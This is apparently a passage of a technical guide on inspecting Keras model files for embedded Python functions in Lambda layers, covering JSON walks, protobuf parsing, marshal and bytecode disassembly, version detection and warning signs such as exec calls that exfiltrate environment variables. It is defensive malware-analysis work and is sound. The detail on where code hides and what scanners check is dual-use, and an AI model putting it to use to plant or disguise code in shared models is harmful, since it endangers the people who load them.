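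After reporting a value, the walk continues into its contents. A list of three items can match by coincidence, and stopping there would miss any real function nested inside it. The inspector can dismiss an occasional false match in a few seconds.

These rules could still miss a function stored in an unfamiliar form, so the walk can also keep a separate list of every string longer than about 60 characters that isn't part of a finding. Ordinary settings such as layer names and number types are shorter than that, and even a one-line function is roughly 100 characters long.

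Very deep nesting can exceed Python's recursion limit and stop either the JSON parser or the walk. No normal architecture comes close to this limit. If a file reaches it, the inspector should record the file as unexamined and treat the nesting as suspicious.

### A worked example

In the architecture below, an outer model contains an inner model, which contains a wrapper layer. The three embedded functions are harmless. One splits text at vertical bars, one halves a number and one squares a number. The example leaves out settings that don't affect the search.

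```
{"class_name": "Sequential", "config": {"layers": [

  {"class_name": "TextVectorization", "config": {
    "split": {"class_name": "__lambda__",
              "config": {"value": ["4wEA...", null, null]}}}},

  {"class_name": "Embedding", "config": {"output_dim": 4}},

  {"class_name": "Lambda", "config": {"name": "halve",
    "function": {"class_name": "__lambda__",
                 "config": {"code": "4wEA...",
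                            "defaults": null, "closure": null}}}},

  {"class_name": "Sequential", "config": {"layers": [
    {"class_name": "Dense", "config": {"units": 4}},
    {"class_name": "TimeDistributed", "config": {
      "layer": {"class_name": "Lambda", "config": {"name": "square",
        "function": {"class_name": "__lambda__",
                     "config": {"code": "4wEA...",
                                "defaults": null, "closure": null}}}}}}
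  ]}}
]}}
```

The walk starts at the outer dictionary, which isn't a function, and goes down through `config` to the list of layers. In layer 0 it reaches `split` and reports the dictionary, then the list inside it. Layer 1 contains only a number. In layer 2 it reports the halving function. Layer 3 is the inner model, so the walk enters a second list of layers, passes the `Dense` layer, goes through the wrapper's `layer` setting and reports the squaring function.

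| Path | Match | Function |
|---|---|---|
| `.config.layers[0].config.split` | `__lambda__` dictionary | Split text |
| `.config.layers[0].config.split.config.value` | List of three items | Same function, merged |
| `.config.layers[2].config.function` | `__lambda__` dictionary | Halve |
| `.config.layers[3].config.layers[1].config.layer.config.function` | `__lambda__` dictionary | Square |

The four matches merge into three functions. The flat filter checks four class names (`TextVectorization`, `Embedding`, `Lambda` and `Sequential`), and only one passes. The filter therefore finds one of the three functions, even with its last step adapted to the newer encoding.

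### Training settings and custom objects

A saved model often includes settings for further training: the optimiser (which adjusts the weights), the loss function (which measures errors) and any metrics. Keras restores these by default when it loads the model, so the inspector should run the walk on them too.

In an HDF5 file, the training settings are in a separate attribute, `training_config`. A custom loss function normally appears there only as a name, so embedded code would be unusual. In a `.keras` archive, the settings are in `config.json` under `compile_config`, where Keras 3 can save an anonymous loss function as a `__lambda__` dictionary. Keras's source code places `compile_config` next to the model's `config` entry, while huntr's sample has it inside that entry. The walk covers both positions.

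Some users load models with `compile=False` to skip the training settings. Keras then doesn't read `training_config` in an HDF5 file, but in a `.keras` archive it removes only the outermost `compile_config` and still processes the `compile_config` of any inner model. An inspector should therefore check the training settings even if nobody plans to train the model.

The same pass can list custom objects, which are layers, losses and other classes that are not part of Keras and whose code is not in the file. In the Keras 3 format, built-in classes have a `module` entry beginning with `keras` and a null `registered_name`. A custom class may have a registered name that combines a package and a class, such as `my_package>ModifiedMeanSquaredError` in Keras' *Serialization utilities*. If the user's program has registered a class under that name, Keras uses it instead of the one given by `class_name`.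 The inspector should record both `registered_name` and `class_name`, since `class_name` alone doesn't determine which class Keras will use.

Older HDF5 and JSON files usually give a class name without a module, so the inspector has to compare it with a list of the layers that Keras provides. According to Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT KERAS 301*, the commercial scanner Guardian checks every layer this way and reports those not on the list. Another scanner, ModelAudit, also looks for custom metrics and for Python files or executables packed into a `.keras` archive, according to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*. Many legitimate models have custom layers, so the inspector can use a finding only to decide which code on the user's machine to examine next.

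### Recording the findings

Each finding should have its own record, detailed enough for another person to locate the same function in the same file. A record for the squaring function might look like this:

```
file:      suspect.keras, SHA-256 3f9a...
source:    config.json
path:      .config.layers[3].config.layers[1].config.layer.config.function
layer:     square (Lambda), inside a TimeDistributed layer
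encoding:  __lambda__ with code, defaults and closure
value:     saved unchanged in finding-03.json
context:   arguments {}
versions:  Keras 3.10.0 according to metadata.json
```

The inspector should save the value exactly as it appears in the file, including line breaks in the code text, so that any later decoding mistake can be traced. For a Keras 2 Lambda layer, the inspector should also save `module`, one of the places where Keras 2 looks up missing names.

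Hashing each code text helps group identical functions. If a model uses one layer in two places, Keras 3 can write the layer's entry twice with the same `shared_object_id`. The loader builds the layer from the first entry it reaches and reuses that layer for the second. The two entries should be identical apart from their paths, so the inspector should report any other difference.

A file with no findings also needs a record of which attributes or archive entries the inspector read and how many dictionaries and lists it visited. Otherwise, nobody can later tell a clean result from a search that stopped early.

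In a `.keras` archive, the Keras version is in `metadata.json`. In an HDF5 file, TensorFlow's saving code writes the version to the `keras_version` attribute and the name of the library that does the arithmetic to the `backend` attribute. The sender can change any of these entries, but they are still worth recording. The inspector needs the Python version to decode the bytecode, and although Keras does not save it, the Keras version narrows down the possibilities.

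## Reading the protobuf metadata of a SavedModel

The layer descriptions in `keras_metadata.pb` are JSON, much like those in an HDF5 file, but each one is stored in a protobuf record that the inspector has to unpack first. Unpacking the records takes about a dozen lines of Python and doesn't require TensorFlow.

### How protobuf stores data

A protobuf message is a series of fields. Each field begins with a tag, which combines a field number with a wire type, a code that the parser uses to find the end of the value. The field names are stored outside the message in a schema, a text file with the extension `.proto`.

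The format's official guide, Protocol Buffers' *Encoding*, starts with a message of three bytes, `08 96 01`:

```
08      00001 000            field 1, wire type 0 (a whole number)
96 01   10010110 00000001    top bits: "another byte follows", "last byte"
        0000001 0010110      top bits removed, order reversed
        128 + 16 + 4 + 2     = 150
```

Text, raw bytes and nested messages all have wire type 2. After the tag comes a length, then that many bytes of content. A record in `keras_metadata.pb` looks like this, with dots in place of some bytes:

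```
0a ..                     field 1: one record and its length
   10 02                  field 2: the number 2
   1a 0c 72 6f 6f 74 ..   field 3: 12 bytes, "root.layer-1"
   22 0f 5f 74 66 5f ..   field 4: 15 bytes, "_tf_keras_layer"
   2a ..                  field 5: the JSON text and its length
```

Protobuf's compiler, `protoc`, can print a message without the schema when run with the option `--decode_raw`. Kreya's *Demystifying the protobuf wire format* shows an example message printed as `1: 150` and `2: "Apple"`. The output has no field names, and because wire type 2 is used for both text and nested messages, `protoc` may choose the wrong one. Kaitai's *Google Protocol Buffers (protobuf)* adds that the bytes don't show which fields may repeat or what their default values are. The missing information makes `saved_model.pb`, with its many levels of nested messages, very hard to read,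 but it matters little in `keras_metadata.pb`, which has only a few fields and keeps most of its information in JSON.

### Compiling the schema

The extraction scripts published by Microsoft and in JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with Lambda Layers containing malicious code* import the schema from `tensorflow.python.keras.protobuf.saved_metadata_pb2`, a private module that TensorFlow's developers can move or delete without notice. The Keras 2 loader, Keras' *load.py* (2018), already imports the schema from `keras.protobuf` instead. Importing the TensorFlow module also requires the TensorFlow runtime, which is better not installed on a machine used for inspection.

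The schema is short enough to compile separately. The field numbers and types below come from pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language that includes a copy of the Keras schema:

```
syntax = "proto3";
package inspect_keras;

message VersionDef {
  int32 producer = 1;
  int32 min_consumer = 2;
  repeated int32 bad_consumers = 3;
}
message SavedObject {
  int32 node_id = 2;        // position in saved_model.pb's object list
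  string node_path = 3;     // for example, root.layer-1
  string identifier = 4;    // the kind of Keras object
  string metadata = 5;      // the description, as JSON
  VersionDef version = 6;
}
message SavedMetadata {
  repeated SavedObject nodes = 1;
}
```

The inspector saves this as `keras_metadata.proto` and compiles it:

```
protoc --python_out=. keras_metadata.proto
```

The generated file, `keras_metadata_pb2.py`, needs only the `protobuf` Python package. The compiler and the Python package should come from matching releases, because code from a newer compiler may not work with an older package. The package name declared in the `.proto` file doesn't affect parsing, because the binary file identifies fields only by number.

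### From the file to the function

The script below follows the same steps as the JFrog and Microsoft scripts but uses the separately compiled schema.

```python
import json
from pathlib import Path
from keras_metadata_pb2 import SavedMetadata

data = Path("copy/keras_metadata.pb").read_bytes()
saved = SavedMetadata()
saved.ParseFromString(data)                        # 1. parse the protobuf

for node in saved.nodes:
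    if node.identifier != "_tf_keras_layer":       # 2. select layers
        continue
    layer = json.loads(node.metadata)              # 3. parse the JSON
    if layer["class_name"] == "Lambda":            # 4. find Lambda layers
        code = layer["config"]["function"]["items"][0]   # 5. take the code
        print(node.node_id, node.node_path, code)
```

For the halving function `lambda x, k=2: x / k`, the JSON in step 3 would include these entries:

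```
{
  "name": "halve",
  "class_name": "Lambda",
  "config": {
    "function": {
      "class_name": "__tuple__",
      "items": [
        "4wIAAAAA...",
        {"class_name": "__tuple__", "items": [2]},
        null
      ]
    },
    "function_type": "lambda"
  }
}
```

The three items are in the same order as in an HDF5 file, and the script prints only the first, the code.

Nested layers are easier to find here than in an HDF5 file. TensorFlow's *Save Keras metadata in a separate folder and raise deprecation warnings*, the code change that introduced the metadata file, added code that goes through every object in the model and writes a record for each Keras layer. A Lambda layer inside an inner model or a wrapper therefore normally has its own record, so the script can find it without searching the inner model.

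Step 2 still covers too few records for a full inspection. Keras' *constants.py* (2019) lists seven identifiers, including separate ones for metrics, recurrent layers and three kinds of model, and the loader processes all seven kinds of record. The inspector should drop the identifier test and run the recursive walk on every record's JSON. The walk will often find the same function twice, because a model's record repeats its layers' settings. The copies should match, so the inspector should report any difference. Two records with the same `node_id` are also suspicious, because Keras keeps only the last one.

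These records usually omit the code of functions outside Lambda layers. A Lambda layer converts its function to text before Keras writes the JSON. If no layer has converted a function, the JSON encoder writes only the function's name, which is `<lambda>` for an anonymous function. The inspector should still note the name.

### Why the code is under "items"

JSON has only one sequence type, so Python's `json` module writes both lists and tuples as arrays, and a program that reads the file can't tell which type the original was.

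Keras needs to distinguish tuples from lists when it rebuilds a model from a SavedModel. According to a comment in the Keras source code, a model given its input shape as a list creates several inputs, while one given a tuple creates a single input. The SavedModel encoder therefore replaces every tuple with a dictionary that has the class name `__tuple__` and holds the contents under `items`. A Lambda layer stores its code, defaults and closure as a tuple, so the encoder wraps them too. The defaults are themselves a tuple, so the example above has a second wrapper around the number 2.

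The HDF5 writer skips this step, so it stores the function as a plain list. An inspection tool should not treat every `items` entry as a function, because the encoder also uses that key for the dimensions of a `TensorShape`.

### Which versions write the file

Before `keras_metadata.pb` existed, Keras stored the same JSON in `saved_model.pb`. That file lists the Python objects that made up the model, and each object defined by a user or a library such as Keras had a `metadata` field. Keras was the only user of the field when TensorFlow deprecated it, according to a comment in TensorFlow's `saved_object_graph.proto`.

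It is uncertain which version made this change. When the loader can't find the metadata file, it warns about models saved before a certain TensorFlow version, which is 2.4 in the original code change but 2.5 in the later Keras source. The original change also added the new file without removing the old field, so a model from that period may contain both. Newer loaders read only the file if it exists, while older ones read only the field, so the inspector should check both.

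| Saved with | Where the Keras descriptions are |
|---|---|
| Keras 2 with TensorFlow 2.3 or earlier | The `metadata` fields in `saved_model.pb` |
| Keras 2 with TensorFlow 2.4 | Either place, or both |
| Keras 2 with TensorFlow 2.5 or later | `keras_metadata.pb` |
| `tf.saved_model.save`, TensorFlow's own saving function | `saved_model.pb` in older versions, nowhere in newer ones |
| Keras 3, through `model.export` | Nowhere |

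Both old and new projects can produce files of this kind. SavedModel was the default format of `model.save` in TensorFlow 2 for years. Keras 2 is still available as a separate package, `tf-keras`, which can write SavedModels according to Keras' *model saving and loading*. The package still receives new features, as the release notes in NewReleases' *pypi tf-keras 2.21.0* show.

Keras 3 can also write a SavedModel, but only for making predictions. Posit's *Export the model as an artifact for inference*, from the documentation for Keras in R, describes the export as only the model's forward pass, which runs without the original code. If the model had a Lambda layer, the export contains the TensorFlow operations that the layer's function produced, but not its bytecode. If a directory supposedly written by `model.export` contains a `keras_metadata.pb`, that file must have come from somewhere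 else, and the inspector should report it.

The older descriptions are readable with a second small schema. Protobuf parsers skip fields they don't recognise, so the schema needs only the fields on the way to the JSON:

```
syntax = "proto3";
package inspect_graph;

message UserObject  { string identifier = 1; string metadata = 3; }
message GraphObject { UserObject user_object = 4; }
message ObjectGraph { repeated GraphObject nodes = 1; }
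message MetaGraph   { ObjectGraph object_graph_def = 7; }
message SavedModel  { repeated MetaGraph meta_graphs = 2; }
```

After compiling the protobuf schema, the inspector parses `saved_model.pb` as a `SavedModel`, goes through the objects in every `meta_graphs` entry and runs the same JSON search on any `metadata` text. Parsing the text version, `saved_model.pbtxt`, requires the `text_format` module from the `protobuf` package, with the option `allow_unknown_field=True`.

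### Can a SavedModel contain Python code?

Published accounts appear to disagree about Lambda layers in the SavedModel format. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs to Create Malicious AI* (Nabeel and Starov, 2025) states that the format "does not support the direct execution of arbitrary Python code like Lambda layers" and associates that weakness with the older HDF5 files. JFrog and Microsoft both publish scripts for extracting Lambda bytecode from a SavedModel, and Microsoft's script recovers the code from a working example.

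Nabeel and Starov's statement holds for the graph in `saved_model.pb` but not for everything in the directory. TensorFlow's description of the core format lists the main protobuf file, the variables and the assets, but not `keras_metadata.pb`. Keras adds that file to store each layer's configuration, which *save model*, TensorFlow's reference page for the Keras saving function, lists separately from the layer's TensorFlow operations.

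If a Lambda layer prints a message and then halves its input, its Keras configuration contains bytecode for both steps, but the graph contains only the division. Python's `print` runs during tracing and adds no operation to the graph. Loading the directory with `tf.saved_model.load` therefore restores only the division, while the Keras 2 `load_model` function can print the message again.

The result can also vary between machines that use the same loading function, because Keras can fall back on the graph. For instance, if a different Python version wrote the bytecode, Keras may fail to rebuild the Lambda layer. The model then usually loads and makes predictions without running the embedded function, but the function could run if the same directory were loaded on a machine with the right version.

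Keras 3 doesn't open SavedModel directories with `load_model`, according to Codemia's programming tutorial *how to load a keras model saved as pb*. Keras 3's `TFSMLayer` runs the graph instead. Inspectors rarely know which software every recipient will use, so they need to check both the Keras descriptions and the graph. A clean result for one doesn't mean the other is safe.

### Missing, empty and damaged files

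A model can contain Lambda layers even if it has no `keras_metadata.pb`. In *Help with Freezing TensorFlow Model*, a question on TensorFlow's discussion forum, a user tried to load a pretrained model that lacked the file. Keras printed its warning about old SavedModels, then warned that a Lambda layer in the model used a Python module that wasn't loaded. Keras must have read the layer's description from `saved_model.pb`.

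If the older `metadata` fields are empty too, Keras has no embedded Python functions to restore from the directory. The model may be a Keras 3 export, it may never have involved Keras, or someone may have deleted the metadata file, which nothing in the directory will reliably show. The operations in the graph still need checking in every case.

If the metadata file fails to parse, the Keras 2 loader stops with an error, but the directory may still be unsafe because `tf.saved_model.load` ignores that file and can run the graph anyway. The cause may be innocent, such as an interrupted download or a repository copied without its large files, which leaves a short text placeholder for each one. The inspector should get a fresh copy if possible and otherwise record the file as unexamined. Protobuf doesn't compress text, so searching the raw bytes for `Lambda` or long base64 strings may still reveal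 a function in a damaged file. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that no function was there, because part of the file may be missing and JSON can encode the same text in more than one way.

Successful parsing is weak evidence that the file is what its name suggests. An empty file is a valid protobuf message with no fields. Even `saved_model.pb` can parse as `SavedMetadata` without an error, because the parser skips everything that doesn't fit the schema and returns an empty list of records. Continuing the earlier script, a size comparison can reveal skipped data:

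```python
saved.DiscardUnknownFields()
if not saved.nodes or saved.ByteSize() != len(data):
    print("No records, or data outside the schema")
```

The comparison also catches most cases where a field that should occur once occurs twice. The official parser keeps the last value, as Keras does, but a simpler tool might show the first. If the protobuf parses but the JSON in one record doesn't, the inspector should mark that node as unexamined and continue with the others.

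## Decoding and disassembling the embedded bytecode

A function extracted from a Keras file is a block of base64 text. To read it, the inspector decodes the text into marshal bytes, turns the bytes into a code object and prints its instructions. None of these steps runs the function. The harder parts are working out which version of Python compiled the function and judging what the instructions do.

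### From text to instructions

The script below does all three steps for one extracted text:

```python
# show.py
import codecs, dis, io, marshal, sys

text = sys.stdin.read()
raw = codecs.decode(text.encode("ascii"), "base64")   # text to marshal bytes
stream = io.BytesIO(raw)
code = marshal.load(stream)                           # bytes to code object
print("Bytes left over:", len(stream.read()))
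dis.show_code(code)                                   # names, constants, flags
dis.dis(code)                                         # instructions
```

The input to the base64 decoder must be the parsed JSON string. In the raw JSON, each line break in the base64 appears as `\n`, and the decoder would skip the backslash but treat the `n` as data. For the oldest Keras files, which don't use base64, `text.encode("raw_unicode_escape")` gives the marshal bytes directly.

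The script uses `marshal.load` on a stream because the more common `marshal.loads` ignores any bytes after the first complete value. Keras doesn't write extra bytes, so the inspector should report any that are left over.

Decoding a Lambda layer's bytecode with `marshal.loads` produces a code object without running it. The documentation for Python's *marshal* module says only that `loads` converts bytes to a value. The code runs only if a program passes the code object to `exec` or wraps it in a function and calls that function. Descriptions of Lambda layers can obscure this distinction because they describe Keras, which builds the function and calls it. JFrog's *KERAS-LAMBDA* says that the code executes when the model is loaded, and HiddenLayer writes that `marshal.loads` decodes the code, which is "subsequently executed".

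The same documentation warns against decoding marshal data from an untrusted source, because the module is not guaranteed to handle malicious data safely. Chen, Xie and Li (2026), in *Beyond Source*, tested how Python handles damaged bytecode. They made random changes to valid bytecode files and ran the results under Python 3.8 to 3.14, for 24 hours per version. Every version crashed, and the 12,404 crashing files fell into 1,009 groups with distinct causes. In 25 groups, Python crashed while loading or saving a code object. In 925, it crashed only after the bytecode had started to run, and the other 59 could not be classified.

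An inspector who never runs the function therefore avoids at least 92% of these crash groups, but not all of them. Chen and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could exploit any of the crashes. They also made only random changes, so the counts say little about what a skilled attacker could build. The decoding should therefore happen in a disposable process inside the isolated workspace:

```
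(ulimit -v 2000000; timeout 20 python3.10 -I show.py < finding.txt > listing.txt)
```

This limits the process to about 2 GB of memory and 20 seconds. The `-I` option stops Python from importing modules from the current folder, where a file from the suspicious package might have the same name as a standard module.

Another approach is to avoid creating a native code object. The xdis library can read marshal data from other versions of Python and has its own type for code objects, according to its PyPI page, *Python cross-version byte-code disassembler and marshal routines*. A bad field then normally causes an ordinary Python error instead of reaching the interpreter's C code. Such libraries may switch to the built-in `marshal` module when the file's Python version matches the running interpreter's, so the inspector should check the type of the returned object.

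### The header of Microsoft's example

The text that Microsoft extracted from its test model begins `4wEAAAAA`. The start of the decoded bytes looks like this:

```
e3             a code object
01 00 00 00    1 argument
00 00 00 00    0 positional-only arguments
00 00 00 00    0 keyword-only arguments
01 00 00 00    1 local variable
02 00 00 00    stack size 2
43 00 00 00    flags 0x43
73             a byte string follows
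0c 00 00 00    its length, 12 bytes
74 00 64 ...   the instructions
```

Marshal puts a type code before each value. For a code object, this is the letter `c`, or `63` in hexadecimal. Marshal adds hexadecimal `80` if later data may refer back to the object, giving `e3`. Each integer takes four bytes, with the least significant byte first. The function's one argument is also its only local variable, since Python counts arguments as locals.

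The stack size is the largest number of values the function needs to hold at once. The flags value 0x43 is the sum of 0x01, 0x02 and 0x40, which Python calls OPTIMIZED, NEWLOCALS and NOFREE. HiddenLayer's printout for its "INFECTED" function lists the same three. The first two are normal for any function. NOFREE means the function captured no values from the surrounding code, so the closure entry in the Keras file should be null.

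Since version 3.6, Python has used two bytes per instruction, one for the instruction's number and one for its argument. Twelve bytes therefore make six instructions, which is how many Microsoft's listing has. Microsoft shortened the published text after the third instruction byte, but the listing and Python 3.10's instruction numbers give the rest:

| Address | Bytes | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
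| 0 | `74 00` | `LOAD_GLOBAL 0 (exec)` |
| 2 | `64 01` | `LOAD_CONST 1` (the text of a short program) |
| 4 | `83 01` | `CALL_FUNCTION 1` |
| 6 | `70 05` | `JUMP_IF_TRUE_OR_POP 5 (to 10)` |
| 8 | `7c 00` | `LOAD_FAST 0 (x)` |
| 10 | `53 00` | `RETURN_VALUE` |

The end of the text is also readable and contains part of a path, `nel_25108/2219814428.py`. This matches the temporary file names that Jupyter gives notebook cells, so the author probably wrote the function in a notebook. The last bytes give the function's first line number, 3, and a table, `08 00 04 07`, which assigns the first 8 bytes of instructions to line 3 and the next 4 to line 10, seven lines later. Microsoft's listing also has line 3 at address 0 and line 10 at address 8.

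A short function can read the header without using `marshal`:

```python
import struct

def header(raw):
    if raw[0] & 0x7F != ord("c"):
        raise ValueError("not a code object")
    for count in (5, 6):
        at = 1 + 4 * count
        size = struct.unpack_from("<i", raw, at + 1)[0]
        if raw[at] & 0x7F == ord("s") and 0 < size <= len(raw) - at - 5:
            integers = struct.unpack_from(f"<{count}i", raw, 1)
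            return integers, raw[at + 5 : at + 5 + size]
    raise ValueError("unknown header layout")
```

For Microsoft's example, it returns the integers 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 67 (0x43) and the 12 instruction bytes. It tries two layouts because the number of integers depends on the Python version.

### Finding the Python version

Neither the marshal data nor the Keras file records which version of Python compiled the function, but the layout and instructions narrow it down:

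| Python version | Integers in the header | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 and 3.7 | 5, with no positional-only count | Jump arguments count bytes |
| 3.8 and 3.9 | 6 | Jump arguments count bytes |
| 3.10 | 6 | Jump arguments count instructions |
| 3.11 and later | 5, with no count of local variables | A `RESUME` instruction at or near the start |

Microsoft's header has six integers, so the bytecode comes from Python 3.8, 3.9 or 3.10. The jump instruction shows that it is 3.10. Its argument is 5 and its target is address 10, so the argument counts two-byte instructions rather than bytes. According to the documentation for *dis*, Python's standard disassembler, this has been the case since version 3.10. The line table also has the 3.10 form.

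The padding function in HiddenLayer's sample has five integers: 1, 0, 1, 4 and 0x13. They fit both the oldest and the newest layout in the table, but the instructions start with `LOAD_GLOBAL` and include no `RESUME`, so the function comes from Python 3.7 or earlier. The code object's stored file path, which includes a folder called `Python37`, confirms this.

The bytecode of a short function without jumps may be valid in several Python versions. Instructions such as `IS_OP` and `CONTAINS_OP`, which first appeared in Python 3.9, rule out earlier versions. Any file paths in the code object also help identify the version, although the sender can change them.

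Decoding with the wrong Python version sometimes causes an obvious error. Python 3.11 would read five integers from Microsoft's header and take the next byte, `43`, as a type code. No marshal type has that code, so decoding should stop. The results are more misleading when two versions share a layout. Python 3.9 can load Microsoft's code object, but it treats the jump argument as a byte address. Address 5 is in the middle of the call instruction, so the jump makes no sense. In a different function, the wrong address could fall at the start of an instruction, and the listing would look reasonable but describe the wrong program. Python 3.12 and 3.13 also share a layout but use different numbers for many instructions. Python's documentation says that loading a code object in the wrong version has undefined results, so it could also cause a crash.

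The disassembler probably used the right Python version if every instruction in the listing has a name, every jump lands on the start of an instruction and the function ends by returning a value. If any check fails, the version may be wrong or the bytecode may be damaged or altered, and trying neighbouring versions usually shows which.

The workspace needs several versions of Python. Chen and colleagues found 228,578 compiled files in packages on PyPI, and the most common version, 3.10, accounted for only 22.5% of them. The `pydisasm` command in xdis, which MacPorts' *py-xdis* lists at version 6.3.0, can disassemble code from many versions with one installation. It needs a `.pyc` file, whose header states the version. The inspector can make one by running this under the Python version believed to be right:

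```python
import importlib.util
from pathlib import Path

start = importlib.util.MAGIC_NUMBER + bytes(12)   # header for 3.7 and later
Path("finding-03.pyc").write_bytes(start + raw)
```

If the version in the header is wrong, the tool will use it anyway and produce a wrong listing. The file should stay out of any folder Python imports modules from, because Python can import a `.pyc` file without its source.

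### Reading a listing

Each line of a listing gives the instruction's address, its name, its numeric argument and, in brackets, what the argument refers to. The first instruction for each new line of source also has the source line number in front. Instructions work on a stack, a pile of values from which Python takes the most recent first. Instructions whose names start with `LOAD` put a value on the stack, and most others take values off and put a result back.

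The function below halves its input. The listing is from Python 3.10, with an explanation added on the right:

```
lambda x: x / 2

 0 LOAD_FAST            0 (x)    put the input on the stack
 2 LOAD_CONST           1 (2)    put the number 2 on the stack
 4 BINARY_TRUE_DIVIDE            replace both with x / 2
 6 RETURN_VALUE                  return the result
```

The next function passes a harmless piece of text to `exec`, which runs text as Python code, and then returns its input unchanged:

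```
lambda x: exec("print('hello')") or x

 0 LOAD_GLOBAL          0 (exec)              put exec on the stack
 2 LOAD_CONST           1 ("print('hello')")  put the text on the stack
 4 CALL_FUNCTION        1                     call exec with 1 argument
 6 JUMP_IF_TRUE_OR_POP  5 (to 10)             if the result is true, keep it

and go to 10; if not, drop it
 8 LOAD_FAST            0 (x)                 put the input on the stack
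10 RETURN_VALUE                               return it
```

`exec` always returns `None`, which counts as false, so Python never takes the jump and the function always returns `x`. The halving function uses only its input and a number, and its result depends on both. The second function calls code outside itself and discards the result.

The second function's 12 instruction bytes are identical to those in Microsoft's example, which sends the user's environment variables to a remote server. The instructions refer to constants by number, and both functions run constant 1. The contents of that constant differ, so a hash or signature of the instruction bytes alone can't distinguish the greeting function from the one that steals environment variables.

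#### Names and constants

`dis.show_code` prints the names and constants that a function uses. The names include global functions, imported modules and attributes such as `environ` in `os.environ`, so they give a quick idea of what the function accesses. But the list of names can be incomplete. The only name in Microsoft's function is `exec`, because `http.client` and `os` appear inside the string that `exec` runs, which Python treats as one constant.

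The inspector has to read any such text as a separate program. Calling `dis.dis` on a string compiles it and lists the instructions without running them. Compiling hostile source can also crash Python, so this step belongs in the disposable process too. `dis.dis` treats raw bytes as instructions, so calling it on marshal bytes by mistake produces nonsense, because it decodes the header and everything after it as instructions.

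#### Defaults, closures and arguments

For the function `lambda x, k=2: x / k`, the second line of the listing becomes `LOAD_FAST 1 (k)`, and the inspector has to look up the value of `k` in the saved defaults. Defaults belong to the last arguments, so a single saved value applies to `k`.

Captured values appear in a listing as `LOAD_DEREF`. HiddenLayer's padding function decodes to these instructions:

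```
 0 LOAD_GLOBAL    0 (_fixed_padding)
 2 LOAD_FAST      0 (x)
 4 LOAD_DEREF     0 (kernel_size)
 6 LOAD_DEREF     1 (rate)
 8 CALL_FUNCTION  3
10 RETURN_VALUE
```

The closure lists its values in the same order as the names, so the function calls `_fixed_padding(x, 7, 1)`.

A Lambda layer's `arguments` can matter even more, because they may contain the code that the function runs. HiddenLayer's test tool stores that code under the name `command_args`. Disassembling the function shows a call to `exec` on an argument with that name, but not the code itself, which is elsewhere in the layer's JSON.

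#### Functions inside functions

If a function defines another function, the inner one is a separate code object among the outer one's constants. In the listing it appears as a `LOAD_CONST` of a code object, followed by `MAKE_FUNCTION`. Since Python 3.7, `dis.dis` has also listed the instructions of inner functions, below those of the outer one. `dis.show_code` describes only the outer function, so the inspector needs to repeat it for each inner one:

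```python
import dis, types

def show_all(code):
    dis.show_code(code)
    for constant in code.co_consts:
        if isinstance(constant, types.CodeType):
            show_all(constant)
```

#### Newer versions

In listings from Python 3.11 and later, one instruction, `BINARY_OP`, covers all the arithmetic, and `CALL` replaces `CALL_FUNCTION`. Gaps between addresses are normal in these listings, because Python now stores small working areas called inline caches after some instructions and hides them by default.

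### Signs that call for review

A typical Lambda function does arithmetic on its input or calls a few TensorFlow or Keras functions. The warning signs below are in rough order of urgency, starting with those that indicate that part of the program is still unread or that the function has the most power.

| | Sign | What to look for | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Running code stored elsewhere | `exec`, `eval`, `compile`, `marshal`, `pickle` | Formulas from a settings file, code that a library generates |
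| 2 | Starting programs or calling compiled code | `os.system`, `subprocess`, `ctypes` | Using a command-line tool or a C library |
| 3 | Using the network | `socket`, `http.client`, `urllib`, `requests` | Downloading a word list or sample data |
| 4 | Reading personal or account details | `os.environ`, `os.getlogin`, paths in home folders | Choosing a GPU or a cache folder |
| 5 | Reading or writing files | `open`, `shutil`, `tf.io.read_file`, `tf.io.write_file` | Loading a vocabulary, keeping a debugging log |
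| 6 | Choosing what to call while running | `__import__`, `importlib`, `getattr`, `globals` | Optional packages, settings that name a function |
| 7 | Long encoded constants | Long text or bytes near `base64` or `zlib` | Lookup tables, a small embedded image |
| 8 | Work that doesn't affect the output | A dropped result, an input returned unchanged | Printing array shapes while debugging |

When a Lambda function contains an `import`, the name of the imported module is a better clue to malicious code than the import itself. Developers often write `import tensorflow as tf` inside the function because the name `tf` may not be defined where someone later loads the model.

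A combination of signs is stronger evidence than a single sign. Microsoft's listing shows signs 1 and 8, and the text it runs adds signs 3 and 4. A mathematical layer is unlikely to read environment variables, open a connection and return its input unchanged.

Each sign needs to be read in context. HiddenLayer's "INFECTED" function imports `os`, a module that can start programs and delete files. Its ten-instruction listing stores the module in local variable 1 but never loads that variable. The function prints a word and returns its input. A search for the name `os` would flag the function even though the import does nothing.

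Dynamic code is common in ordinary Python. Chen and colleagues searched the source code in 1,034,843 package files from PyPI for text such as `exec(`, `eval(`, `importlib` and `marshal.`, and found at least one match in 23.4% of them. A simple text search overcounts, because it would also match calls such as PyTorch's `model.eval()`, which only switches a model out of training mode. Those packages are whole programs, while a Lambda function is usually a line or two of mathematics, so the same names are much harder to explain in a Lambda layer. Nobody appears to have measured how often they occur there.

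Microsoft goes further and treats any Lambda layer as a sign of suspicious activity, but HiddenLayer's padding function is a counterexample. A Lambda layer is a good reason to read the function, but the verdict should depend on what the function does. The table also works only on readable code, and an attacker can disguise names and constants.

### Decompiling to source

A disassembler translates each instruction separately, while a decompiler tries to reconstruct the Python source. The source is shorter and easier to read, but reconstructing it involves guesswork because different source can compile to the same instructions. JFrog's procedure for Keras files uses the decompiler pycdc, also known as Decompyle++. PyLingual, a newer alternative, supports every released version of Python since 3.6, according to Ecosyste.ms' *PyLingual*.

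pycdc can read a bare code object if the user gives the Python version, and PyLingual works on `.pyc` files. PyLingual is available as a website and as a program to run locally. The local version may be less accurate at reconstructing loops and branches, but the website requires sending the function to someone else's server.

Chen and colleagues tried both decompilers and Python's own tools on 204,904 compiled files from PyPI, using the matching version of Python for each file:

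| Tool | Result counted as success | Files tried | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| `marshal` | A code object | 204,904 | 99.83% |
| `dis` | A listing | 204,551 | 99.98% |
| pycdc | Source code | 204,904 | 99.66% |
| PyLingual | Source code | 204,904 | 99.999% |

The tools failed on different files. In one package, `dis` stopped with an error on 42 files that PyLingual could decompile. When one tool fails, the inspector should try another before recording the function as unread.

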